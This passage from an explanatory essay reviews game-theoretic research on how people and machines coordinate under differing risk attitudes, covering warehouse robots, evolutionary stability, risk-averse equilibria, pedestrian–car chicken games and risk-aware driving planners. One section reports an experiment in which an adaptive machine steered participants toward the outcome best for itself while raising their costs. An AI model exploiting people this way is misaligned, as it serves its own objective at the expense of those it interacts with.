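| Average | 66.7% |
| Average minus 0.2 times the variance | 81.6% |
| Entropic, risk-averse (β = −0.5) | 87.8% |
| Average of the worst 20% of cases | 93.3% |
| Worst case | 100% |

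### One person and one machine

Mohammadi and colleagues study populations, so applying their thresholds to a single pair is only an illustration. Suppose a warehouse worker and a robot can each go to a heavy crate that takes two to lift (A) or to a pile of small parcels (B). The firm credits each with what they move themselves. If both go to the crate, they earn 4 each. If they split up, the one at the crate can't lift it and earns nothing, while the one at the parcels earns 3. If both go to the parcels, they get in each other's way and earn 2 each.

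The robot is risk-neutral and the worker has the risk-averse attitude above. If each is 80% confident that the other will go to the crate, the robot goes to the crate and the worker goes to the parcels. They fail to meet even though they are equally optimistic and agree on the best outcome. This happens whenever both have the same confidence and it is between 67% and 88%.

Uncertainty about the worker's type makes coordination harder. Suppose every worker is 80% confident that the robot will go to the crate, but only 30% of workers are risk-neutral and the rest are risk-averse. A robot that knows these figures expects a worker to join it at the crate 30% of the time, well below the two-thirds it needs, so it goes to the parcels. The risk-neutral workers then wait at the crate alone. The robot could avoid this by committing to the crate first. A worker who sees it waiting there chooses between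 a certain 4 and a certain 3, so her risk attitude no longer matters.

The firm could also credit both with the average of what the two moved, which would make a mismatch worth 1.5 to each. The thresholds would fall to about 17% for the robot and 24% for the worker, so both would go to the crate even with modest confidence. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, call an equilibrium *super-dominant* if it pays at least as well as the other and its action is at least as good in the worst case, with at least one comparison strict. They prove that in a symmetric game with two actions, the threshold for the super-dominant action stays below one half for every entropic risk attitude. In the warehouse, the better outcome and the safer one conflict because a mismatch hurts only the party that chose A. A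 person and a machine that share every payoff equally don't face this conflict in a symmetric game.

### When a population has mixed risk attitudes

In Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang's model, agents repeatedly meet random partners from one population. At each step one agent may change her action. She usually chooses the best response to the current share of the population choosing A, but occasionally makes a mistake. A state is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang find these states by comparing how many mistakes it takes to move between equilibria.

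The main example has 100 agents, of whom 30 are risk-seeking with β at 2 and 70 are risk-averse with β at −0.5. When the risk-seeking agents choose A and the risk-averse agents choose B, 30% of the population chooses A. That is above the risk-seeking agents' threshold of 2% and below the risk-averse agents' threshold of 88%, so nobody wants to switch. The risk-seeking agents average only 1.2 in this split, but they score it at 3.4 because they put heavy weight on the chance of getting 4. The risk-averse agents average 2.3. The overall average is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone chose B and 4 if everyone chose A. Every agent would prefer that everyone chose A, even by her own risk score, because a certain 4 is the best anyone can get.

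The population nevertheless drifts into the split and stays there.

| Move | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone on B → split | 3 |
| Split → everyone on B | 28 |
| Everyone on A → split | 13 |
| Split → everyone on A | 58 |

Three mistaken switches to A are enough for the risk-seeking agents to follow, and reversing this takes 28 mistakes. Thirteen mistaken switches to B reduce the share on A to 87%, just below the level the risk-averse agents require. The risk-averse agents would return to A from the split only if 58 of them chose it by mistake.

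In large populations, the split is the only stable outcome when the share of risk-seeking agents lies between about 4% and 76%. More generally, two groups' thresholds must differ by more than 50 percentage points for such a split to be the only stable outcome. The thresholds of risk-neutral machines and risk-averse people with the attitudes above are 67% and 88%, too close together to meet this condition. The formulas imply that they would all settle on B, whatever the mix, and earn 2 each.

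Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how many agents a planner must change to get everyone onto A. They start with 100 risk-neutral agents, who would settle on B, and make some of them risk-seeking with β at 2. Changing 34 agents makes full coordination on A the only stable outcome. If those 34 play A and the rest play B, 33 mistakes by the rest bring the number on A to 67, enough for risk-neutral agents to prefer A. Returning to that split from full coordination on A takes 34 mistakes. If the planner changes only 33 agents, moving in either direction takes 34 mistakes, so the split and full coordination on A are both stable.

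With between 6 and 32 changed agents, the split is the only stable outcome and the average payoff falls below the original 2; for example, it is about 1.92 with 17 changed agents. Stopping in this range therefore leaves the population slightly worse off than having no programme. Making the changed agents more risk-seeking does not reduce the number required. Changing more agents also fails if each change is too weak to bring the threshold below one half. A planner who adds new risk-seeking agents instead of changing existing ones needs 51, because the original 100 all remain risk-neutral.

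The figure of 34 also depends on the original agents' risk attitude. If they were as risk-averse as in the first example, the planner would need to change 76 of them. Designers can set a machine's risk attitude more easily than a person's, so they might use bold machines to draw people towards A. But those machines would have to make up three quarters of this population, and until they did, they would often choose A and earn nothing.

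These results describe the very long run, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't estimate how long convergence takes. If agents make mistakes 1% of the time, 28 mistakes are so unlikely to accumulate before anyone corrects them that a real population could stay wherever it started. The agents in the model also cannot talk, remember particular partners or commit to an action, but a person and a machine that work together every day may do all three.

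The earlier paper by Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang covers populations whose members share one risk attitude. When the payoff-dominant action is not the safer one, as in this game, large populations settle on the payoff-dominant action if β is above a single critical value and on the safer action if β is below it. If mistakes are equally likely however much payoff they lose, the critical value here is about 0.28, so mild risk seeking by everyone would be enough to reach the payoff-dominant outcome. The pattern is the same if agents make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff, though the critical value may differ. The paper also covers two populations whose members interact only with the other population, which is closer to people and machines in separate roles. A super-dominant equilibrium is then stable whatever the two risk attitudes are, but part of the remaining analysis is left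 open.

### Equilibria with risk aversion built in

Another approach is to put risk aversion into the definition of equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) defines a *risk-averse equilibrium* as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other when each player maximises average payoff minus γ times the variance that the other player's behaviour causes. Each player must also give every action at least a small probability ε, to represent mistakes.

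In the warehouse game, suppose ε is 1%, so that neither party can be more than 99% sure of what the other will do. When γ is small, both nearly always going to the crate is still an equilibrium. This equilibrium disappears once γ exceeds about 4.1, because the 1% chance of waiting alone then adds more to the variance penalty than the crate adds to the average payoff. The concept then selects the only remaining equilibrium, at the parcels, even though it pays 2 instead of 4.

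Slumbers and colleagues prove that every finite game has a risk-averse equilibrium. This is not obvious, because Fiat and Papadimitriou had found that adding variance to players' objectives leaves almost all games without an equilibrium in randomised strategies. Slumbers and colleagues also show that, for a fixed opponent's strategy and any desired average payoff, some value of γ leads to the strategy with the lowest variance, though a designer may not know that value in advance.

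One way to compute an equilibrium in a small game is to let each player repeatedly play the risk-averse best response to the other's average behaviour so far. If the strategies settle, they form a risk-averse equilibrium, but in some games they may not settle. In a simulated hunting game where two agents could cooperate for a large prize or play safe, this method reached the safe outcome and the risk-neutral methods tested did not. It also reduced crashes in a driving simulation. A designer should want these results when a failed attempt at coordination has serious consequences. In the warehouse, where a failed attempt only loses some time, the same caution would be wasteful.

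*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) uses risk aversion mainly to make equilibria easier to compute. No efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general, even with two players. Mazumdar and colleagues change two assumptions. Players are averse to the randomness in their opponents' actions but not to randomness in their own, because aversion to one's own randomising can leave a game with no equilibrium. Players also make *quantal responses*, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. An equilibrium under these assumptions is called a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*.

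These equilibria can be computed efficiently in every game with finitely many players and actions if the players are sufficiently risk-averse and sufficiently imperfect. The required levels do not depend on the payoffs, so a designer can check the condition before knowing the payoffs. The result also covers games that last a fixed number of steps. In those games, players are also averse to randomness in the environment, which is context-driven risk.

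In the warehouse game, the two assumptions can affect which equilibrium the parties reach. Suppose each party's odds of going to the crate instead of the parcels are exp(4d), where d is the difference between the two scores. Two risk-neutral parties can then settle into going to the crate about 98% of the time, or into almost never going. If both have β = −0.5, only the second pattern remains, so making equilibria easier to find doesn't guarantee a good one.

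Mazumdar and colleagues compared their concept with how people played 13 two-player games in economics experiments. For each game, they found levels of risk aversion and imperfection that reproduced people's average strategy to within 1% and also met the condition for efficient computation. This shows that the concept can describe human play, but they fitted the levels to behaviour that had already been observed. A stricter test would be to fit the levels on some games and use them to predict play in others.

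In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) apply the same concept to training language models. Two versions of a model compete to produce the response that people would prefer, and each uses a risk measure to score its chance of being preferred. Horwitz and colleagues prove that this game has a single equilibrium, which a model can find by playing against itself. But uniqueness relies on one version winning exactly when the other loses, and on a penalty for straying from a reference model, so the proof doesn't extend to a person and a machine trying to coordinate.

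### How people adapt to a machine that adapts to them

Another influence on the outcome, tested in experiments with people, is how the machine adjusts to the person. Suppose a person chooses a number h and a machine chooses a number m, each trying to minimise their own cost. The machine's cost is ½m² − hm + h², as in an experiment described below, so its best response is m = h. The person's cost, invented here for simplicity, is (h − 2)² + m².

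If the machine adjusts very slowly, m hardly changes while she tries different values of h. She picks h = 2 and the machine drifts to m = 2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine responds at once, she finds that raising h also raises m, so she minimises (h − 2)² + h² and picks h = 1. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. If the machine overreacts and sets m to ten times h, she keeps h close to zero, where the machine's cost is lowest.

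| Machine's behaviour | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts very slowly | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives its best response at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sets m to ten times h | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.96 | 0.02 |

The person does her best in every row, given how the machine behaves.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 20 new participants. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen, which showed their current cost, as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action. In the first experiment, the machine continually adjusted its action to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, participants' actions were close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they were close to the human-led Stackelberg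 equilibrium, where participants had lower costs.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same pattern with people recruited online. They tested four groups of 30 at five speeds of machine adaptation, in 25-second trials. In the version they report most fully, participants used a mouse to control two numbers. Both numbers were −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. Over the last five seconds of each trial, the typical choice was near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly. At a middle speed, it was close to zero, halfway between them.

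Three groups saw their cost as the size of a circle. The fourth saw a small map of the costs around the cursor, and these participants ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium. The map showed what each nearby move would cost if the machine did not react, so it guided them towards the best response to the machine's current action. Extra information can therefore lead a person to a worse outcome if it leaves out the machine's reaction.

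In their second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine estimate how the participant responded to it and then choose its best rule given that response. Repeating this moved play towards an equilibrium in which each party's expectations about the other's reactions are correct. The participants did better as a result, and the machine did worse. The change was statistically significant for the parties' rules of response but not for their actions.

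In the third experiment, the machine used a rule like the one in the last row of the table. It tried slightly stronger and weaker reactions, measured its own cost and moved towards whatever lowered it. Over repeated rounds, this brought participants' actions to the point that was best for the machine, and their own costs rose. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. The machine never estimated what the participants were trying to achieve, and they responded well throughout. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that the same methods could help people with impaired movement, but that machines with misaligned goals may need restrictions.

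Robots that physically assist people may also settle into a stable pattern quickly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), 20 participants made wrist movements with and without a robot's help while the robot estimated their cost functions. For a typical participant, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds, at what the paper calls an apparent Nash equilibrium.

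Neither Chasnov and colleagues nor Isa and colleagues varied risk attitudes. Participants' costs followed fixed formulas with no element of chance, and neither team measured participants' attitudes to uncertainty. The experiments show that the way a machine adapts can move people between different kinds of equilibrium, but each game had only one Nash equilibrium, so the results don't show whether a cautious person and a bold machine would meet at the crate.

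## What changes when only the person can be hurt?

In the taxi and warehouse examples, people lost time or money when the outcome was bad. To represent personal harm, such as a pedestrian's death in a collision, a model needs a separate loss for each party. The usual choice is the game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

### A crossing game

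Suppose a pedestrian and an automated car reach an unmarked crossing together, and each must go or yield without seeing the other's choice. Going while the other yields is worth 1, and yielding is worth 0. If both go, they collide, and the payoff is −99 for the pedestrian and −9 for the car, whose objective counts repairs, delay and legal trouble. The table lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
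|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −99, −9 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium the pedestrian always goes and the car always yields, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. A party has reason to randomise only if going has the same expected payoff as yielding, which is 0. If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian's expected payoff from going is (1 − q) − 99q, or 1 − 100q, which equals 0 when q is 0.01. If the pedestrian goes with probability p, the car's expected payoff from going is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, which equals 0 when p is 0.10.

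The pedestrian therefore goes ten times as often as the car, although she has eleven times as much to lose, because each side's probability of going depends on the other side's loss. The car must go rarely enough that stepping out is a fair gamble for a pedestrian who could lose 99. The pedestrian can go more often and still leave the car a fair gamble, because the car could lose only 9. Both yield in 89.1% of encounters, the pedestrian crosses first in 9.9%, the car goes first in 0.9%, and they collide in 0.1%.

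Oddly, changing one side's losses or risk attitude changes only how often the other side goes. If the manufacturer raised the car's collision cost from 9 to 99 to make it more careful, the car would still go 1% of the time, but the pedestrian would go 1% of the time instead of 10%. If the collision cost stays at 9 but the pedestrian is risk-averse, scoring her losses with the entropic risk measure at a = 0.05, the car must go in only about 0.035% of encounters for her to be indifferent between going and waiting. The car's rate therefore falls from 1% to that level, while she still steps out 10% of the time.

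### A car that optimises against past behaviour

Real pedestrians and cars seem unlikely to settle on these probabilities. The pedestrian would need to know the car's objective, and since both actions are equally good for her, she has no reason to keep to exactly 10%. Small departures also tend to grow. If pedestrians go slightly less often, the car does better by always going, which gives them a reason never to go.

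The same instability affects a firm that optimises its car against recorded behaviour. Suppose its records show that 9% of pedestrians step out, and it treats this figure as fixed. The average payoff from going is then 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10, so the optimised car always goes. Until pedestrians learn to stay back, 9% of encounters end in a collision. If the records had shown 11%, the optimised car would always yield, and pedestrians would learn that they can always cross.

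The car's objective makes the first outcome worse. When 9% of pedestrians step out, always going earns the car 0.10 more per encounter than always yielding, but lowers the pedestrian's average payoff from 0.09 to −8.91. A car that added her payoff to its own would count a collision as a loss of 108, and would go only if fewer than one pedestrian in 110 stepped out. Predicting her behaviour better would not fix the car's objective, which leaves out most of the harm.

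### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

Manufacturers are unlikely to program a car to drive at pedestrians even 1% of the time, and if the car always yields, the equilibrium is for the pedestrian always to go. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study such encounters. In its game of "crosswalk chicken", as UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes it, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but claims her right to cross in front of a self-driving car, because she knows it will obey the law and will not be drunk or distracted. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing, which an automated car cannot do. He adds that pedestrians can cross safely only if speeds and sight lines leave the car room to brake.

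Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out in its account of his work. Suppose automated cars always yield, human drivers fail to yield in 10% of encounters, and the two look alike. In the crossing game, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that a car fails to yield is below 1%, so pedestrians would wait until more than 90% of cars were automated. If automated cars were visibly marked, pedestrians could step out in front of them from the first day they were on the road.

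A car that yields to everyone at a busy crossing may never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, a video study and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may exploit cautious vehicles. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) simulates similar games and suggests that cities may need new traffic rules.

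In the crossing game, a car that always yields never hits anyone, so none of this shows that exploitation is dangerous. The pedestrian gets a payoff of 1 every time, and only whoever is waiting for the car loses. Millard-Ball imagines cities in which pedestrians dominate the streets.

### Chicken played one step at a time

Real pedestrians and cars can also watch each other approach. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) proposed a model of this, called sequential chicken, in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* Each party's path to the crossing point consists of equal boxes. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one box (slow) or two (fast). They collide if both are in the last two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time. The model measures all losses in seconds, so the collision penalty is the amount of time a person would give up to avoid a collision.

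Each turn has four possible combinations of speeds, each leading to a new pair of positions. If the value of every later position is known, these four outcomes form a small game like the one in the table above, and its equilibrium gives the value of the current position. The solution therefore works backwards from the crossing point.

Suppose both parties are three boxes away. If both go fast, they land in box 1 together and collide. If both go slowly, they land in box 2, and any choice on the next turn takes them both into the collision zone. They are safe only if one goes fast and the other slowly. With a large penalty, each should therefore yield with a probability close to one half. When they are further away, they still have time to resolve the conflict, so each is less likely to yield on any one turn. The conflict ends once one party slows down and the other doesn't, because the faster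 one then goes first.

Camara and Fox argue that a car playing this way avoids freezing, because a very small chance of collision is a credible threat that makes some pedestrians yield. They also suggest that the car could use a milder threat, such as coming uncomfortably close. The car would have to carry out a milder threat more often. If the pedestrian lost 3 instead of 99 from a clash in the crossing game, the car would have to go in 25% of encounters to keep her indifferent.

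The published accounts disagree about what happens when a crash hurts one side more. Camara and Fox report that the weaker party then yields more often. Soni and Fox (2026) report in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that the stronger party yields less often and the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same. Neither result matches the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game, where a larger loss for the pedestrian makes the car yield more. Games of chicken have several equilibria, and the sequential model uses its own rule to choose among them, which may explain the difference. A car designer should check which equilibrium each prediction is based on before relying on it.

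### Experiments with pedestrians

Researchers first tested sequential chicken on pairs of people, using board games and then walking versions. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory experiments of this kind, in which a single parameter was enough to fit the model. Later studies used virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the participant. The model fitted people's behaviour each time, but with a smaller collision penalty than one would expect in real traffic.

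Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 pedestrians crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment. The vehicle used the model to choose its speed, with a collision penalty of 100 seconds.

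Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a conflict, and pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these. The model matched the increase in pedestrian yielding between four metres and one metre from the crossing point. Within the last metre, it predicted that about half of pedestrians would yield, but nearly all did. Few pedestrians got that close without having already yielded.

The best-fitting collision penalty was three seconds, which cannot be a measure of personal harm, because no one would accept being run over to save three seconds. Participants had little to fear from a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second with a human ready to stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that the penalty partly reflects discomfort at being so close to the vehicle. The experiment supports the model's account of how yielding builds up during an approach, but it can't show how people behave when they could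 be badly hurt.

The passenger had to stop the vehicle three times. The pedestrians all said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are too few to estimate how common this behaviour is, but they are direct examples of people taking more risks because they trusted a safety system.

### When exploitation makes the road more dangerous

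Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that human drivers who exploit cautious automated cars can increase the danger for everyone. They model a large population of human drivers who repeatedly meet automated cars. In each encounter, each side is either conservative or aggressive, and, as in the game of chicken, does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

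Human drivers gradually change their behaviour according to their own short-term reward. Zhang and colleagues use three standard models of this. In replicator dynamics, a driver compares herself with another driver chosen at random, and the better the other driver is doing, the more likely she is to copy them. In Brown–Nash–von Neumann dynamics, drivers switch to an action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the population's average. In Smith dynamics, they compare the two actions directly and switch in proportion to the difference in reward. The main simulation weights the three models equally.

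Each encounter also carries a small crash risk, which human drivers ignore when they adapt. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that crashes are too rare for drivers to judge from experience, and that people who crash may stop driving. The pedestrian in the crossing game, by contrast, takes exact account of the chance of losing 99. The automated cars can estimate the risk because they pool their data.

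Two aggressive drivers always produce the lowest total reward and the highest risk. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four types of encounter by which of the other two combinations is best.

| Type | Example | Highest total reward | Lowest crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | junction with stop signs | both conservative | both conservative |
| B | narrow road with falling rocks | both conservative | one aggressive |
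| C | changing lanes | one aggressive | both conservative |
| D | changing lanes at high speed | one aggressive | one aggressive |

The rewards and risks come from a simulated narrow road with gravel on either side, adjusted to represent each type. In the type A version, two conservative drivers receive 65.5 each. When an aggressive driver meets a conservative one, the aggressive driver receives 96.8 and the conservative driver receives 17.9. Two aggressive drivers lose 69.2 each. The chance of a crash is 78 in 100,000 if both drivers are conservative, 109 if one is aggressive, and 147 if both are.

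Worst-case control makes the car conservative in every encounter. Human drivers then find that they can get a payoff of 96.8 instead of 65.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that under all three models, the drivers eventually become aggressive every time. The crash risk rises because the conservative car has to swerve onto the gravel to keep a safe distance.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side is conservative in 73.6% of encounters. When the car is conservative at this rate, human drivers do equally well with either action. If it is conservative less often, they do better by being conservative themselves. The proposed policy therefore keeps the car near this threshold, making it more aggressive when too few human drivers are conservative and less aggressive as they approach the target. The rewards and risks above give the following long-run results.

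| Car's policy (type A) | Conservative human drivers | Crashes per 100,000 encounters | Human's reward | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always conservative | 0% | 109 | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 73.6% | 95 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Proposed policy | 100% | 86 | 52.9 | 73.8 |

The proposed policy has the lowest crash risk and the highest total reward, but it nearly halves the human driver's reward compared with a car that always gives way. It may also change who gets hurt. When the human is aggressive, the car swerves onto the gravel. The car is aggressive in about a quarter of encounters, and the human presumably swerves in those, since the model treats both sides alike. If the car were an empty delivery vehicle, always giving way might lead to more crashes but fewer injuries. The model can't be used to check this, because it has only one risk figure for each encounter, regardless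 of who is harmed.

The advantage is also largely confined to type A. In types B and D, crash risk is lowest when one driver is aggressive, so a car that always gives way is already as safe as any policy under which human behaviour settles. In type C, the best alternative reduces crashes only from 73.0 to 72.8 per 100,000. The mixed equilibrium produces about 148 crashes in type C and 67 in type D, compared with 73 and 44 for the conservative car.

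Worst-case control becomes the more dangerous choice only after enough people have learned to exploit it. The type A simulation begins with 90% of human drivers conservative, and at that point the always-conservative car has a crash risk of 81 in 100,000, lower than the 86 that the proposed policy eventually reaches. Zhang and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation and leave the short-term effects to future work. As evidence that people behave like the simulated drivers, they cite an earlier experiment in which participants exploited computer players that always cooperated, and another in which people cooperated less when they realised their partner was a machine.

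### Drivers with different risk attitudes

Drivers in that model choose between two actions and care only about average reward. In dynamic driving games, each driver adjusts speed and steering continuously and has their own risk attitude. *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (Wang, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) and *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra and colleagues, 2022) both use the entropic risk measure to represent these attitudes.

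In these games, a driver's cost is typically a sum of squares that penalises hard braking or steering and being in the wrong place. As a simple example, suppose two drivers are merging and the gap between them is 7 metres too short. The first widens it by u₁ metres and the second by u₂, and a random disturbance w, with a standard deviation of one metre, also affects it. Each driver's cost is the square of her own adjustment plus the square of the remaining shortfall:

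uᵢ² + (7 − u₁ − u₂ + w)².

Under the entropic measure with parameter a, this becomes

uᵢ² + k(7 − u₁ − u₂)² + a constant, where k = 1/(1 − 2a).

Risk aversion thus makes a driver act as if the shortfall mattered more. A risk-neutral driver has a k of 1, a risk-averse driver with a at 0.25 has a k of 2, and a risk-seeking driver with a at −0.5 has a k of 0.5. Each driver's best response is to move by k times the average shortfall that remains. Two risk-neutral drivers each move 2.33 metres. If the risk-averse driver meets the risk-seeking one, the first moves 4 metres and the second moves 1, which leaves a shortfall of 2. A more cautious driver therefore yields more, whereas in the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game, a pedestrian's caution changes only what the car does.

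The formula breaks down as a approaches 0.5. The probability of a large disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−w²/2), while the entropic measure multiplies its cost by a factor that grows like exp(aw²). At a = 0.5 the two cancel out, and the average becomes infinite. Every plan then has an infinite score, so the planner cannot rank them. Control theorists call this "neurotic breakdown". More noise lowers the limit on a, which drops from 0.5 to 0.125 when the standard deviation is two metres.

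For a longer manoeuvre, the planner starts at the last step and works backwards. If the cars' motion is linear and the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the entropic score of a quadratic cost is also quadratic, so each step has the same form as the one after it. A set of equations called a Riccati recursion carries the weights back from one step to the next. At each step, the planner solves for both drivers' best responses together. The result is a feedback equilibrium, in which each driver has a rule for reacting to the current positions of all the cars.

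Real cars do not move linearly, and real costs are not exactly quadratic. Wang and colleagues therefore guess the drivers' paths, approximate the game around that guess, solve the simpler game, and repeat with the new paths. They tested the method in scenarios such as roundabouts and report that it led to safer and more time-efficient driving than methods that ignored either the drivers' interaction or their risk attitudes.

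Chandra and colleagues applied this kind of planner to merging, after estimating each human driver's risk attitude from her driving style. The automated car yielded to aggressive drivers and kept a greater distance from them, much as the cautious driver does in the example above. In a user study, participants could tell aggressive simulated drivers from conservative ones by their trajectories, which shows that changing the risk parameter changes driving in ways people recognise. The study does not show that real drivers follow the entropic measure, or that people are safer around such a car.

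Yielding to aggressive drivers is sensible as long as drivers' attitudes to risk stay fixed. But if drivers learn that the car yields to anyone who seems aggressive, the planner gives cautious drivers a reason to drive aggressively too.

### Who should keep the person safe?

When only the person can be hurt, a designer may want the robot to do more than its equal share to keep her safe. One way is to plan for the worst she might do. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) treats the person as an opponent who tries to maximise the robot's cost. The robot commits to a series of movements, and the imagined opponent responds with the most damaging movements available.

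If the human opponent could do anything, the robot would keep as far away as possible and get little done. Christie and Losey therefore consider only human movements close to what the robot predicts, and let the designer choose how large a deviation to allow. In simulations with up to ten people, allowing larger deviations led to fewer collisions but longer journeys. The method first solves a simplified version of the game with linear motion and quadratic costs, then improves the answer by trying random changes to both sides' movements.

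In the user study, 24 participants walked around a room collecting bricks for a Lego tower while a small drone circled the same space. Each spent five minutes with the new method and five with an older one that relies on the linear-quadratic approximation. Under the new method, the drone came within half a metre of participants significantly less often, and they rated it as safer. The drone also completed slightly more circuits, but not significantly more. Both methods solve a game between the robot and the person, so the study mainly shows the benefit of solving the game more accurately. It doesn't compare worst-case planning with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour.

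The other approach treats the person as a partner who will contribute little to safety. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) studies a human and a robot carrying a long object past obstacles. Both must satisfy the same safety constraints, such as keeping the right distance apart, but one may put more effort into satisfying them than the other.

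In the merging example, if the two drivers are required to open the full 7 metres and each minimises the square of her own adjustment, any split that adds up to 7 is an equilibrium, because neither can do less without breaking the requirement. A responsibility parameter α selects one split by setting the first driver's share, so she moves 7α metres and the other moves 7(1 − α). When α is 0.5, each moves 3.5 metres, and when it is 0.05, the first moves 0.35 and the second 6.65. Pustilnik and Borrelli select an equilibrium in the same way for more complicated constraints, by adjusting the penalty each party assigns to breaking them, with α as the person's share.

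The researchers tested this in 200 simulated runs for each value of α. The simulated person followed a set path with random variations and never reacted to the robot. With equal responsibility, the pair avoided every obstacle in 59.5% of runs. With α at 0.05, they did so in 75%, and the robot used slightly less effort because it reacted earlier instead of waiting for the person to help. Because the simulated person never helps, the test favours a robot that expects no help. Even at the best setting, a quarter of the runs failed, which would be far too many if a failure could injure someone.

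The person had little chance to adapt in either study. Participants had five minutes with each version of the drone, and the simulated carrier couldn't change its behaviour at all. Over months of use, people might leave more of the safety work to the robot. That would do little harm where the robot can always stop or move aside, as the car can in the crossing game. It would be more dangerous where moving aside is risky, as on Zhang and colleagues' gravel road, or where the person is holding the other end of a heavy object.

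## How can a machine learn how much risk a person accepts?

A taxi can adapt to its passenger's risk attitude only if it can estimate that attitude. In the games in the previous sections, the machine starts with a list of possible types, a probability for each and a description of how each type behaves. A real firm starts only with records of what people chose, and perhaps of what they said they wanted.

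### Three explanations for one cautious choice

Suppose a passenger in the first taxi example takes the back road, which is five minutes slower on average but never jams. She may be risk-averse, or she may be risk-neutral but believe that the fast road jams every other day instead of every tenth. She may also have a different goal, such as enjoying the view, which is worth six minutes of extra travel to her. Two further choices would show which explanation is right.

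| Passenger | Fast road or back road, on an ordinary day | The same roads, when the fast road is certain to take 25 minutes | A certain wait of 30 minutes, or a draw from ten cards (nine mean 20 minutes, one means 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (mean-variance, θ = 0.05) | back | fast | certain wait |
| Believes jams come every other day | back | fast | draw |
| Enjoys the view | back | back | draw |

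The middle question removes the uncertainty, so only the passenger who likes the view still takes the back road. The cards keep the uncertainty but show the odds and remove the view, so only the risk-averse passenger still plays safe. A firm would learn more from these two choices than from a thousand ordinary trips, because all three passengers take the back road on every ordinary trip.

The firm needs one more question to distinguish a passenger who dislikes unknown odds from a pessimist. Suppose she thinks the chance of a jam could be anything from 10% to 50% and plans for the least favourable figure. She would answer all three questions in the table like the pessimist. The firm could then let each of them choose between a prize if the fast road jams tomorrow and the same prize if she draws one of three marked cards out of ten. The pessimist would bet on the jam, because she thinks it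 has a 50% chance and a marked card has only a 30% chance. The passenger who dislikes unknown odds would draw a card, because the chance of a jam could be as low as 10%.

### What actions reveal about a risk measure

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, usually on the assumption that they minimise their average cost. Singh and colleagues assume instead that a person uses a coherent risk measure, which means that she acts on the most pessimistic distribution in a set called the risk envelope. The envelope contains only the true distribution if she is risk-neutral and has accurate beliefs, and every distribution if she plans for the worst case. Learning her risk attitude therefore means learning which distributions are in the envelope.

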